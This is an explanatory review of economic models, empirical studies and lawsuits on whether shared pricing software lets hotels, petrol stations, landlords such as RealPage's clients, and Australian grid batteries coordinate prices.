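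However, the vendor does change how prices respond to demand. A hotel without the software doesn't know which segments are strong, so its profit depends only on its competitors' average price. It can undercut a high average price, but it can't take advantage of prices that are high only in strong segments. The vendor can therefore recommend more extreme prices, which raises its subscribers' profits without making it more attractive to go without the software. In the example, the vendor recommends 70 in weak segments and 130 in strong ones.

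The price is therefore above the competitive level in strong segments and below it in weak ones. Guests lose overall. In the example, the hotels and the vendor together gain 50 per hotel compared with the benchmark, while consumer surplus falls by 175. In Harrington's earlier two-firm model, *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), the greater sensitivity to demand also lowers consumer welfare and raises industry profit, and the effect is larger when products are closer substitutes.

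The finding about average prices favors defendants in lawsuits over pricing software, and one of those defendants had retained Harrington. According to the paper, nobody connected with that litigation funded the study or had a right to review it.

### Punishing a deviation that no rival has seen

A subscriber can ignore the recommendations. If every other hotel charges 130 in a strong segment, a hotel earns the most there by charging 122.50. If the others charge 70 in a weak segment, it earns the most by charging 77.50. All the hotels earn more if they all follow the vendor's prices, but each would earn still more by deviating while the others follow them.

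The vendor that Harrington and Ortner describe deters subscribers from overriding its recommended prices by permanently refusing to serve any that do. To detect an override, it only has to compare the price it recommended with the price the hotel charged. No competitor has to notice the deviation or start a price war, and the other subscribers' prices don't change.

The threat works only if a hotel would lose something by being cut off, so the vendor has to charge slightly less than the software is worth to the hotel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the vendor recommends prices of about 71 and 129, which makes the software worth 449 per period to each hotel, and it charges 444. A hotel that overrides the prices gains about 44 once and then loses about 5 in every later period. Those losses are also worth about 44 today, which is just enough to deter the hotel.

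If the hotels cared only about the present, the vendor could get them to follow no prices except the benchmark ones, 80 and 120. A discount factor of 0.5 is enough for them to follow recommendations of about 75 and 125.

So this vendor coordinates only how its users' prices respond to demand. It gets them to charge prices that none would choose alone, without any agreement among them.

Refusing service is much less useful for keeping prices at the cartel level. If the other hotels averaged 150, a hotel would gain from losing the software, earning 12,656 instead of 11,700. To hurt that hotel, the vendor would have to lower the prices it recommends to everyone else. Harrington and Ortner consider this unrealistic as a response to one small firm.

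Harrington and Ortner's vendor also has no reason to hide demand from its users, because the share of strong segments never changes and subscribers are no more tempted to cheat in one period than in another. It recommends a different price for each level of demand, so a subscriber that knows the rule can work out which segments are strong. Sugaya and Wolitzky's algorithm hides high demand because the firms in their model are most tempted to cheat in a boom.

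### A vendor that works for a cartel

Harrington's *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* studies a vendor that maximises its users' joint profit. This vendor builds in a supracompetitive markup, which is larger when the software responds better to demand.

A firm that leaves the scheme can undercut the others but loses the software. In the seafront example, suppose that the vendor charges no fee, subscribers always follow its prices, and any hotel can leave while the others stay. The software's ability to track demand is worth 450 to each hotel, which is enough to keep the hotels subscribed at an average price of up to about 128. If demand varied only half as much, between 135 and 165, the software would be worth less, and the highest average price that kept them subscribed would be about 114.

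Harrington argues that a vendor paid to recommend prices without improving them is inherently suspicious, because coordination is the only thing it could plausibly be selling. Enforcement is harder against a vendor with excellent software, which has an innocent explanation for its fees but could also run a more profitable cartel.

A vendor might get its users to subscribe together even if they never speak to each other. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) describes one possible method, a contract that supplies the software only if enough competitors also sign up. A hotel then can't stay out and undercut the others, because if it refuses, nobody gets the software. At the cartel's prices it would earn 11,700 with the software and 10,000 without it, so it would pay up to 1,700 instead of 450. Harrington expects such a contract to attract antitrust scrutiny and suggests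 that a fee that falls as more firms subscribe would be subtler. The competitive average price in Harrington and Ortner's model therefore depends on each firm believing that its own decision won't affect whether others subscribe.

### Testing for an agreement

Harrington derives a test for an agreement from the difference between these two kinds of vendor. If firms agree to adopt the software, the vendor acts as the manager of a cartel of its users. As more firms join, fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, so the users' average price rises. If each firm decides independently whether to adopt, the users' average price stays the same however many do.

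Applied to the seafront hotels, his formulas give these average prices:

| Share of hotels using the software | Users' price with an agreement | Other hotels' price with an agreement | Everyone's price without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 107 | 101 | 100 |
| 50% | 117 | 102 | 100 |
| 75% | 131 | 106 | 100 |
| 100% | 150 | – | 100 |

Investigators could also look at non-users' prices, which rise with adoption too, or check whether users charge more than non-users. Harrington prefers to rely on users' prices because non-users may take time to react, and users with lower costs might charge less than non-users despite an agreement.

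The test requires data on who adopted the software and what they charged, with enough variation in adoption across places or over time. It can miss an agreement if hotels with high costs adopt first, because users' average price may then fall as hotels with lower costs join, even though all the users are colluding. The test also fails if every hotel belongs to the cartel, including those without the software, because prices are then high at any adoption rate.

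An investigator with access to the software could instead audit it by checking how its recommended prices change with the adoption rate. Suppose adoption rises from half the hotels to all of them. Without an agreement, the recommended price rises from 120 to 130 in strong segments but falls from 80 to 70 in weak ones. With an agreement, it rises from about 137 to 180 in strong segments and from about 97 to 120 in weak ones. Harrington suggests that an agreement is likely if prices rise with adoption at most levels of demand.

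When Harrington published the January 2024 draft of the test, he said that no party in the current cases over pricing software had retained him.

### What a common vendor does with rivals' data

Harrington and Ortner assume that demand in a segment is equally strong for every firm. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal study demand shocks that affect one seller at a time, such as a wedding party that wants to stay at one particular hotel. They compare algorithms that can respond only to the seller's own shocks and algorithms that can also respond to competitors' shocks.

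Sharing this information makes prices respond more strongly to both kinds of shock and move together more closely. If one hotel fills up with wedding guests, the software can raise the other hotel's price as well. Both this effect and the harm to consumers are greater when one vendor designs all the algorithms than when each firm designs its own. Total welfare, which also includes the sellers' gains, rises when firms share information but design their algorithms independently, and falls when a common vendor designs them.

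Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, reach a more favourable conclusion for markets with limited capacity. In their model, sharing occupancy data makes firms compete harder, because they compete over the actual level of occupancy each time instead of the average. Collusion also becomes less worthwhile as occupancy rises, since a nearly full hotel can't take many of its competitor's guests.

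This is a serious challenge for applications to hotels and apartments, where capacity clearly matters. In Harrington and Ortner's model, hotels can accept any number of guests. But a capacity limit doesn't remove the concern about a vendor that deliberately maximises its users' joint profit, especially in a quiet season, when hotels would otherwise compete to fill their many empty rooms.

### German petrol stations

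Some of the best-known evidence on pricing software comes from Germany, where it became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used prices from every station in the country between January 2016 and December 2018.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. According to a summary with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a later version used four measures, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and counted about 20% of stations as adopters.

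Comparing adopters with non-adopters could mislead, because a well-managed station might both adopt the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by subsidising software or training staff, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. The method would still mislead if brands also changed their pricing policy at the same time.

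In markets with two stations, average margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, when both adopted the software, but didn't change when only one did. Margins also didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations forecast demand, those without competitors should have gained too.

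The reported effect varies between versions of the study. In an early working paper, Assad and the same colleagues put it at 28% for two-station markets. Clark and Ershov report almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, and one of the researchers put it at 30% in a talk for MSI (2024). The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the central finding that margins in these markets rise only if every station adopts.

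None of this shows that a common vendor coordinated the stations, because the researchers couldn't see whose software each one used. At least two vendors, a2i Systems and Kalibrate, supply pricing software to German stations, so two competing stations might have had the same vendor or different ones. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of whose software each station uses. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

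The details also fit a different explanation. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and the stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. Assad and colleagues suggest that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. The algorithms wouldn't have needed a hub to learn this. German stations have to report price changes in real time and the data are available to consumer apps, so a station could see a competitor's price cut and punish it by cutting its own price.

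Harrington seems too generous in citing the study as a successful trial of his test because adopters' prices were higher where more stations had adopted. His test is for firms that use the same vendor, and he notes that it doesn't apply to markets with only two firms, because an agreement there would have to include both. More importantly, if separate algorithms can learn to avoid price wars, prices will rise with adoption without any agreement. A positive result would then be a good reason to investigate but weak proof of an agreement.

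### How much depends on the assumptions

Harrington and Ortner's vendor can cut off a disobedient hotel at no cost because each hotel is a negligible part of its business. A vendor that earned a tenth of its revenue from one hotel chain would find this much harder. But their finding about average prices doesn't require many firms. Harrington's two-firm model gives the same pricing rule if demand varies enough.

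The threat also depends on the vendor having no competitors. In the model, a hotel that loses access goes back to charging one price everywhere. If it could buy equally good software elsewhere, it would lose little and could still see which segments were strong and undercut the high prices the vendor recommends there. The vendor would then probably have to bring its recommendations closer to the competitive benchmark. Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that competition between vendors protects customers, arguing that several pricing hubs used by rival sellers can still produce effects like those of price-fixing.

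The vendor must also know what its users actually charge. A hotel that enters the recommended rate in its booking system and then gives guests a free dinner has cut its price without the vendor noticing. Harrington and Ortner leave out this kind of cheating.

Their assumption that firms know the vendor's pricing rule is even less realistic, since vendors keep their algorithms confidential. Harrington and Ortner defend it as a simple way to model firms that learn about the software over time. But the vendor keeps its average price competitive only because hotels can judge what they would earn without the software. A manager who sees profits rise after subscribing may credit the software, without realising that a hotel outside the scheme would have gained even more from its competitors' high prices. A vendor with such clients might be able to charge a higher fee by recommending higher prices.

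Subscribers in the model follow every recommendation, but some real firms regularly override theirs. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that a theory should explain these overrides, and that a recommendation may influence a firm's price even when the firm doesn't adopt it exactly.

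## Apartment rents and RealPage

RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords, who are free to charge something else. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, and in January 2025 it added six property management companies to the case. The department alleged that they had illegally agreed to share confidential data through the software and use the software to align their rents. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, so the federal claims against it never went to trial.

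### What the software collected and recommended

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes three RealPage products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar take data directly from landlords' property management software, including rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Lease Rent Options (LRO) uses data that landlords enter themselves, which has sometimes included confidential information.

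AIRM uses one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and two others to predict whether existing tenants will renew. It uses these predictions and other inputs to calculate a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reproduces a YieldStar screen that gives the manager two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates".

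Landlords accept 80–90% of the recommended rents, according to press coverage that Calder-Wang and Kim cite. RealPage has put the figure below 50%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The figures may count different things. For example, one might include only rents that match the recommendation exactly, while the other also includes rents close to it. A recommendation can also affect the rent when the landlord rejects it. A landlord that had planned to raise the rent by $10 might refuse a recommended increase of $50 and settle on $30.

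### How RealPage encouraged landlords to accept

The amended complaint (GovInfo) alleges that AIRM and YieldStar made it easy to accept a recommendation and more time-consuming to decline one. It also alleges that RealPage pushed clients to let the software accept recommendations automatically, and that its pricing advisors acted as a "check and balance" on property managers. Landlords that wanted to use their own advisors allegedly had to send them on a multiday certification course, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

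Rules called guardrails could override the model's calculation, and the Justice Department alleges that they tended to push rents up. One guardrail set a floor and a ceiling based on competitors' data, but the software enforced only the floor. With a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $1,900, for example, the software would raise a calculated rent of $1,450 to $1,500 but could recommend a calculated rent of $1,950 unchanged. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent for a floor plan once that floor plan reached its target occupancy.

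These features make a recommendation harder to refuse, but they don't punish a landlord for refusing it. Harrington and Ortner's vendor, by contrast, enforces its prices by threatening to withdraw the software. A federal court in Nashville, which handled the renters' own lawsuits, noted that the alleged conspiracy had no enforcement mechanism. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), this was one reason the court declined to treat the case as straightforward price-fixing.

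### What landlords could see

RealPage has said that its software combines anonymous data and gives landlords no insight into competitors' prices. This is plausible for a system that takes in competitors' leases and returns only a recommended rent. But the complaint alleges that landlords also shared information directly, by regularly calling one another and discussing pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. The YieldStar presentation that Calder-Wang and Kim reproduce also includes a manager's screen with competitor data, although these could be just advertised rents.

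A landlord could look up a competitor's advertised rent but could not easily tell whether the competitor was following RealPage's recommendation without seeing that recommendation. RealPage had both the rents and the recommendations, and the complaint alleges that its algorithm monitored compliance, according to JURIST's *US DOJ sues landlords over rent price-fixing algorithms* (2025).

Some landlords allegedly told each other how they used the software. According to the Justice Department, Greystar's director of revenue management gave a competitor, Willow Bridge, Greystar's standard settings for accepting recommendations automatically. These included the daily and weekly limits and the days on which Greystar used the feature. Executives from Willow Bridge and LivCor, another landlord, also discussed acceptance rates in a user group. Such information could reassure a landlord that its competitors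 usually followed the software, but it wouldn't reveal a secret discount on a particular apartment.

The evidence on whether landlords understood the software's aim is mixed. The complaint alleges that both RealPage and the landlords knew the software's design aligned prices, and that they used a version of the saying "a rising tide lifts all ships". The Justice Department also quotes a landlord who had "always liked" the product because its algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing". A RealPage executive allegedly told a landlord that competitor data could help it spot a chance to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

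If the quotation is accurate, at least one landlord knew that the recommendations used competitors' private data and welcomed this. But RealPage hasn't published the details of its method, and Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear whether the software maximises each building's profit or the combined profit of all its users.

RealPage's description of the product is ambiguous too. In a passage quoted by JURIST, the company says the software curbs landlords' instinct to cut rents dramatically in a weak market, but also their instinct to hold rents steady while they lose tenants. The company also promises to find every opportunity to raise rents, even in a falling market. A landlord who read this would expect higher rents, but could still think of the software as a disciplined way to run one building.

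### Rents in weak and strong markets

Calder-Wang and Kim used annual data on asking rents and occupancy in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. To find out which landlords used pricing software, they searched archived surveys from an industry conference, press releases and social media, and recorded when each management company adopted the software and which product it chose.

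By 2019, users of the software managed 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments, and they included all 20 of the largest management companies. The data give only each building's manager in 2019, so the study may count some buildings as using the software before they did. The researchers argue that this error would make the software's measured effects too small.

They then compared how rents changed at users and non-users in the same metropolitan area and quarter of the rent range. Their preferred method gives these differences:

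| Year | Users' rents relative to non-users' | Users' occupancy relative to non-users', in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −3.7% | +0.4 (not significant) |
| 2011 | +0.1% (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| 2013 | +1.3% | −0.5 |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 |
| 2017 | +2.4% | −0.7 |

Users of the software cut their rents more in the recession and raised them more in the recovery than non-users did. Calder-Wang and Kim take this as strong evidence that the software helps landlords respond to demand. The occupancy figures are less convincing. Landlords that cut rents faster in 2009 should have filled more apartments, but the estimated gain is too small to be statistically significant, and one of the study's alternative methods gives a small fall that is also not significant.

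The higher rents after 2012 could reflect better forecasts or coordination, since both would raise rents and leave more apartments empty in a boom. The researchers therefore looked at whether users charged more when more of their neighbours used the same product. As the software spreads, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together if it only helps landlords respond to demand, but rents should rise and occupancy should fall if it coordinates them.

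They found the second pattern. Their estimates imply that if YieldStar's share of the apartments in a census tract rises from 20% to 70%, its users charge about 2% more and have an occupancy rate about 2 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures are 3.6% and 2.8 points. In larger areas, defined by zip code, the YieldStar effects are not statistically significant.

Harrington's test for an agreement to adopt pricing software looks for a similar rise in users' prices. Unlike the study of German petrol stations, Calder-Wang and Kim's study of apartments identifies whose software each firm used. However, they warn that differences in landlords' costs could produce the same pattern. A wave of new buildings in a fashionable neighbourhood might also produce it, since rents and vacancies could rise at the same time.

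### Whose profit the rents maximise

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% on its own would lose about 3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1%, they would lose only about 1.3%. Landlords would therefore charge more if they maximised their joint profit than if each maximised its own.

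The study describes this difference with a conduct parameter, the weight a landlord gives to the profits of other users of the same software when setting rents. It is 0 if each landlord considers only its own profit and 1 if users maximise their joint profit. For each assumed value, the researchers calculated the markup that landlords would choose and subtracted it from the actual rent to estimate the landlord's costs. If the assumed value is right, the unexplained part of these costs should be unrelated to things that affect only markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

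For example, suppose two buildings use the same software and are alike, except that one has neighbours that also use it and charges $1,825, while the other has neighbours that don't and charges $1,800. If landlords consider only their own profit, both buildings should have roughly the same markup, so the first must have higher costs. If the software's users maximise their joint profit, the first building's higher markup explains the $25 difference. The more often such price differences appear near other users of the software, the less believable it is that unexplained cost differences cause them.

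For 2009–2017, joint profit maximisation fits the rents of both YieldStar users and LRO users significantly better than competition does. The test statistics are 2.82 and 2.21 in the study's table, and 2.93 and 2.67 in its text, all above the usual threshold of 1.96. The test finds no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups of users. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but says that it kept the databases separate. For 2018–2019, the test can't distinguish full coordination among all users from competition, although it favours partial coordination.

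The LRO result weakens the case that pooled private data is the main cause of the higher rents. According to the Justice Department, LRO didn't need the same kind or amount of confidential data from competitors as YieldStar did. Yet LRO users' rents also fit joint profit maximisation, and they rose more steeply with adoption than YieldStar users' rents did.

Calder-Wang and Kim list possible explanations for the coordination without claiming to know how it arises, and some require no intention to collude. For example, a pricing program might learn from periods when competing buildings all raised their rents together. Few tenants would have moved between them, so the program could wrongly estimate that renters barely react to price and recommend rents that are too high. RealPage and its users could then profit from coordination without knowing it.

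### What it costs renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised users' rents by an average of $25 a month in 2019, about 1.4% of the average rent in their ten-city sample. For the 4.2 million apartments that use the software nationwide, this comes to about $1.25 billion a year. They report $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their own monthly total of $105 million. If all of RealPage's users had coordinated after the merger, the estimated increase would be $53 a month.

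The researchers calculated the national total by assuming that ten cities are representative. They consider it a likely underestimate because it leaves out any rent increases by non-users, who can charge more when their competitors do.

RealPage called the federal claims "devoid of merit" and accused the Justice Department of making a scapegoat of "pro-competitive technology", according to Fortune (2024). Some evidence suggests that the software makes landlords more efficient. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were about 1.5 times the most profitable level in 2009–2011, then fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 times that level, so non-users seem to have been slow both to lower rents and to raise them. In Seattle, the software lowered users' rents overall in 2009, but by 2019 faster responses and coordination were both raising them.

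An article from PYMNTS argues that limited capacity, which makes collusion less worthwhile in Froeb and colleagues' model, can explain why the coordination effect is modest. A landlord may also leave an apartment empty to wait for a better offer, so vacancies alone don't prove collusion. But waiting doesn't easily explain why vacancies increase as more neighbours use the same product, and Calder-Wang and Kim's model already includes costs that rise steeply as a building fills up.

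A more difficult objection is that pooled information can change rents even if nobody colludes. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, including Takuo Sugaya, 2026) investigates how much of RealPage's effect on rents comes from information and how much from collusion.

### Do the rents fit selective disclosure?

Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that RealPage's prices broadly fit their model of selective disclosure, in which prices follow demand when demand is weak but stay at one high level when demand is strong.

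RealPage users cut their rents more than non-users in 2009, but an ordinary forecasting tool could have had the same effect. The distinctive prediction is that rents stop responding to demand in a boom, and there is little evidence for this. Users' lead over non-users in rents grew until 2015 and then stayed roughly level, which shows only that both groups' rents were then rising at a similar pace. Annual averages are also too coarse to reveal a single rigid price.

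The alleged guardrails suggest the opposite. If the software enforces the floor but not the ceiling, recommended rents will be rigid in a weak market and flexible in a strong one. Apartments also differ from one another, which largely removes the reason for hiding demand in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. Selective disclosure is possible, but software that simply responds to demand explains the same rents with fewer assumptions.

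### What the 2025 settlement changes

The Justice Department announced the proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. These are its main terms:

| Channel | What the settlement restricts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' data in today's recommendation | RealPage must generally use only the landlord's own data and public data | Data from another metropolitan area for buildings without enough history, and some survey data from before 30 September 2024 |
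| Competitors' data in model training | Non-public data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Training on older pooled data, mostly without rents |
| Features that push landlords to accept | RealPage can't reward acceptance or obstruct overrides, and rents must be able to fall below the floor as far as they can rise above the ceiling | Automatic acceptance, if each landlord chooses its own settings |
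| Contact outside the software | No new market surveys, no talk of pricing strategy at user meetings, and no confidential data from pricing advisors | User meetings and pricing advisors |

The first restriction matters most for day-to-day pricing. If many leases in the building across the street are about to expire, RealPage can no longer use that fact to set a landlord's rents. The training rules allow a model to learn from past data but not from current local conditions. RealPage's three existing models can't use a geographic variable narrower than a state, and new models trained on non-public data can't distinguish between parts of the country.

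None of the settlement terms that the Justice Department describes requires the software to maximise each landlord's own profit. A model could follow all the data rules and still recommend high rents if it assumed that competitors would match every increase. RealPage also still receives each landlord's own data, so it can tell who follows its recommendations, even though it can't pressure them to comply. But the settlement gives the government access to RealPage's code, and a monitor will check compliance for three years, so investigators would have a chance to spot such a problem.

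The settlement includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing and requires court approval, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025). RealPage agreed to follow the terms before the court approves them. A RealPage executive had already said the company had removed non-public data from its software, according to DCReport's *Lawsuit Claims Algorithmic Price-Fixing Inflated Costs for Millions of Renters*. The judgment lasts seven years once entered, but the government can end it after four.

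### Later settlements and rulings

Several landlords have settled as well. The Justice Department proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025 and Greystar that August, according to its *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. Willow Bridge reached a deal with the department in 2026, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

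The largest payments came from the renters' class action in Nashville. Citing a filing of 15 October, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements. They cover people who rented apartments between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings with a licence for RealPage's software. The total of nearly $360 million is less than a third of what Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies for a single year. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants denied wrongdoing and the court didn't decide who was right.

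RealPage has argued that its federal settlement also resolves the states' claims. The states asked the North Carolina court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia has a separate lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords, with a jury trial set for 29 March 2027. By early November 2026 the judge had cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

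## Grid batteries in Australia that share bidding software

Software for large batteries on Australia's power grid can write and submit a new bid every five minutes. This gives battery owners less time to review its decisions than landlords who use RealPage, who can look at a recommended rent and charge something else. The bids are also public, so anyone can calculate what the electricity price would have been if one battery's bid had been different. A study from August 2026 uses such calculations to test whether batteries that share software are bid in ways that protect one another's profits.

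### How a battery makes money

AEMO, which operates Australia's National Electricity Market, runs an auction in each region every five minutes. It accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand and pays every successful seller the price of the most expensive offer accepted. Batteries usually charge in the middle of the day, when solar power makes electricity cheap, and sell in the evening.

A battery can divide its power among ten price bands. For example, a 100-megawatt battery might offer 40 megawatts at $90 per megawatt-hour and the other 60 at $300. (All amounts here are in Australian dollars.) If the market price is $150, the battery sells 40 megawatts and keeps the rest of its energy for later. The owner has to fix the ten prices by 12:30 pm the day before, but can move power between bands until shortly before each auction.

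A battery owner can have an innocent reason to hold power back, because selling at 5 pm leaves less to sell at 7 pm, when the price may be higher. The best bid therefore depends on forecasts for the rest of the day, and most owners leave the calculation to software. In a submission to the Australian government, Tesla (2026) says that owners who use its Autobidder software set limits and priorities, such as price thresholds and how much charge to keep, and that the software adjusts the bids within them.

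### Two large providers

The study covers 52 batteries between April 2025 and February 2026. AEMO's registration data don't show whose software a battery uses, so the study relies on company filings, owners' public statements and the make of the hardware. It links 42 batteries to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder bids for 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic for 10, and together they control about two thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

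| Region | Largest provider | Its share of capacity with a known provider |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Fluence | 63% |
| Queensland | Tesla | 59% |
| Victoria | Tesla | 57% |
| South Australia | AGL, an energy company with its own system | 29% |

The evidence of software use is weaker for Tesla than for Fluence. For half of the 14 Tesla batteries, the study found no direct public evidence and inferred use of the software from other clues, typically the battery's Tesla hardware. The study also could not determine whether an owner changed provider during the year.

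### Bids that move together

On 1 July 2025, AEMO started publishing how much energy each battery had held the previous day. Until then, competitors had to infer this from a battery's past purchases and sales.

Batteries with the same software already tended to revise their bids at the same time before the reform, and they did so more afterward. Among pairs in the same region, the correlation in timing rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for those with the same software and stayed at about 0.04 for those with different software.

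The prices at which they offered power changed less. The correlation between offer prices stayed at 0.37 for pairs with the same software in the same region, while it fell for every other kind of pair. The reform may therefore have kept these batteries' offers from becoming less alike, as other pairs' offers did, but it didn't make them more alike.

None of this requires coordination, because two batteries with the same forecast will raise their bids at the same time even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. The software vendor in Harrington and Ortner's model also makes prices respond more strongly to demand without raising the average price. In the study's own theoretical model, this effect grows as fewer providers control more of the capacity. Consumers lose in that model because prices rise most when they use the most electricity.

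The reform also seems to have helped batteries bid better for their owners. The study tested changes to a random sample of energy bids. The share of bids for which at least one change would have earned the owner more than a dollar extra fell from 21.7% before the reform to 8.8% afterwards.

### What stored energy is worth

To judge whether a battery held back too much, the study has to estimate what the energy was worth if the owner kept it. Suppose a battery has one megawatt-hour left, and the price later in the evening is equally likely to be $80 or $200. The owner can expect to earn $140 by waiting. Ignoring wear and energy losses, the owner should sell now only if the current price is above $140.

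The study extends this reasoning to the whole day by working backwards from 10 pm, when it values any leftover energy at the average overnight price. For each earlier interval, it compares selling now with the best expected outcome from waiting. The result depends on the time, the current price, demand, and how full the region's batteries are. The study repeats the estimate every week using prices from the previous 90 days.

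For the months before July 2025, the study also has to estimate how full each battery was from the power flowing in and out. Compared with the figures AEMO published later, this method's typical error was about 7% of a battery's capacity.

### Re-running the market

The main test starts with a battery that offered some of its power just above the market price and so didn't sell it. The study moves 10%, 25% or 50% of that power into the price band where it would sell, leaves all other bids unchanged, and recalculates the region's price. It then works out how much each battery in the region would have gained or lost, including any change in the value of its stored energy.

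In the example above, suppose that the price is now $151 and the battery is holding back its last megawatt-hour. If the battery offered this energy at a lower price, the energy would sell and the market price would fall to $150. The owner would get $150 instead of the $140 it expects later, a gain of $10. But a competitor's battery that uses the same software is selling 15 megawatt-hours in the same interval, so the competitor would lose $15.

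An owner that cared only about its own profit would want to sell. Software that maximised the two owners' joint profit would hold the energy back, because selling would reduce that profit by $5. The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight on other users' profits, as in Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rents, so selling adds 10 − 15λ dollars to the software's objective. A battery that holds back therefore behaves as if λ were at least two thirds.

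A single missed sale could be a mistake, so the study combines 46,677 possible changes to the evening bids of 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries. For each value of λ, it finds the changes that would still have been worth making and sums the squared missed gains. The best estimate of λ is the value that makes this total smallest.

### What the test found

The estimates are at or close to 1 when a provider controls roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity near the margin (capacity offered within one price band of the market price). This corresponds to about 20% to 60% of installed battery capacity. In these cases, 83% of the protected profit went to owners other than the one holding back.

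An estimate of 1 does not prove full coordination and is the least informative part of the result. The test uses only bid changes that tend to lower the price and so hurt other sellers. Putting more weight on their losses nearly always makes the missed gains look smaller, which pushes the estimate towards 1 even when other batteries' profits explain almost nothing. Tesla's estimate stays at 1 even when the study shuffles the losses at random among the bid changes.

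It is more useful to ask how much of the total missed gain, measured in squared dollars, disappears at the best estimate of λ:

| Provider's share near the margin | Tesla: estimate of λ | Tesla: missed gains explained | Fluence: estimate of λ | Fluence: missed gains explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
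| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Joint profit therefore explains at most about a quarter of the missed gains. The rest must come from batteries being held back for other reasons, or from the study misjudging what their energy is worth.

The jump at 30% may have causes other than the software starting to coordinate at that point. A provider with few batteries near the margin has little to gain from coordinating them. If the competitor in the example were selling only 5 megawatt-hours, it would lose $5, and even software that maximised joint profit would sell. The comparison is also partly between regions. In Queensland, for instance, Tesla's share is between 30% and 70% in 98% of evening intervals, so evidence on smaller Tesla shares comes mostly from other regions. Above 70%, too few cases have several owners to draw a conclusion.

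### What it costs

Missing the sale that would have earned an owner the most typically kept the price $1.28 per megawatt-hour higher, about 1% of the usual evening price in the sample. Because this price applies to all electricity in the region, the study estimates that consumers pay about $5.5 million more a year.

The study describes this estimate as conservative because it changes only one battery's bid at a time, whereas coordinated batteries might all hold back. But the estimate also counts every missed sale that would have been profitable and lowered the price as an effect of shared software, though owners may have missed some of these sales for other reasons.

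The battery owners gained very little. The study separately looks at cases where selling would have been profitable for the owner but not for the software's users as a group. In these cases, the owners gave up about $29,000 over the sample period, and competitors with the same software kept about $54,000. Most of what consumers paid went to other power producers, which also received the higher price. The owners' loss was spread over 19 batteries, so an owner would have struggled to notice it.

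### Other reasons to hold back

To check that the software matters, the study replaced each group of batteries sharing software with 500 random groups from the same region that had different software and owners. The random groups were matched to the real ones on number of batteries and installed capacity. None of them explained the missed gains as well as the real groups did.

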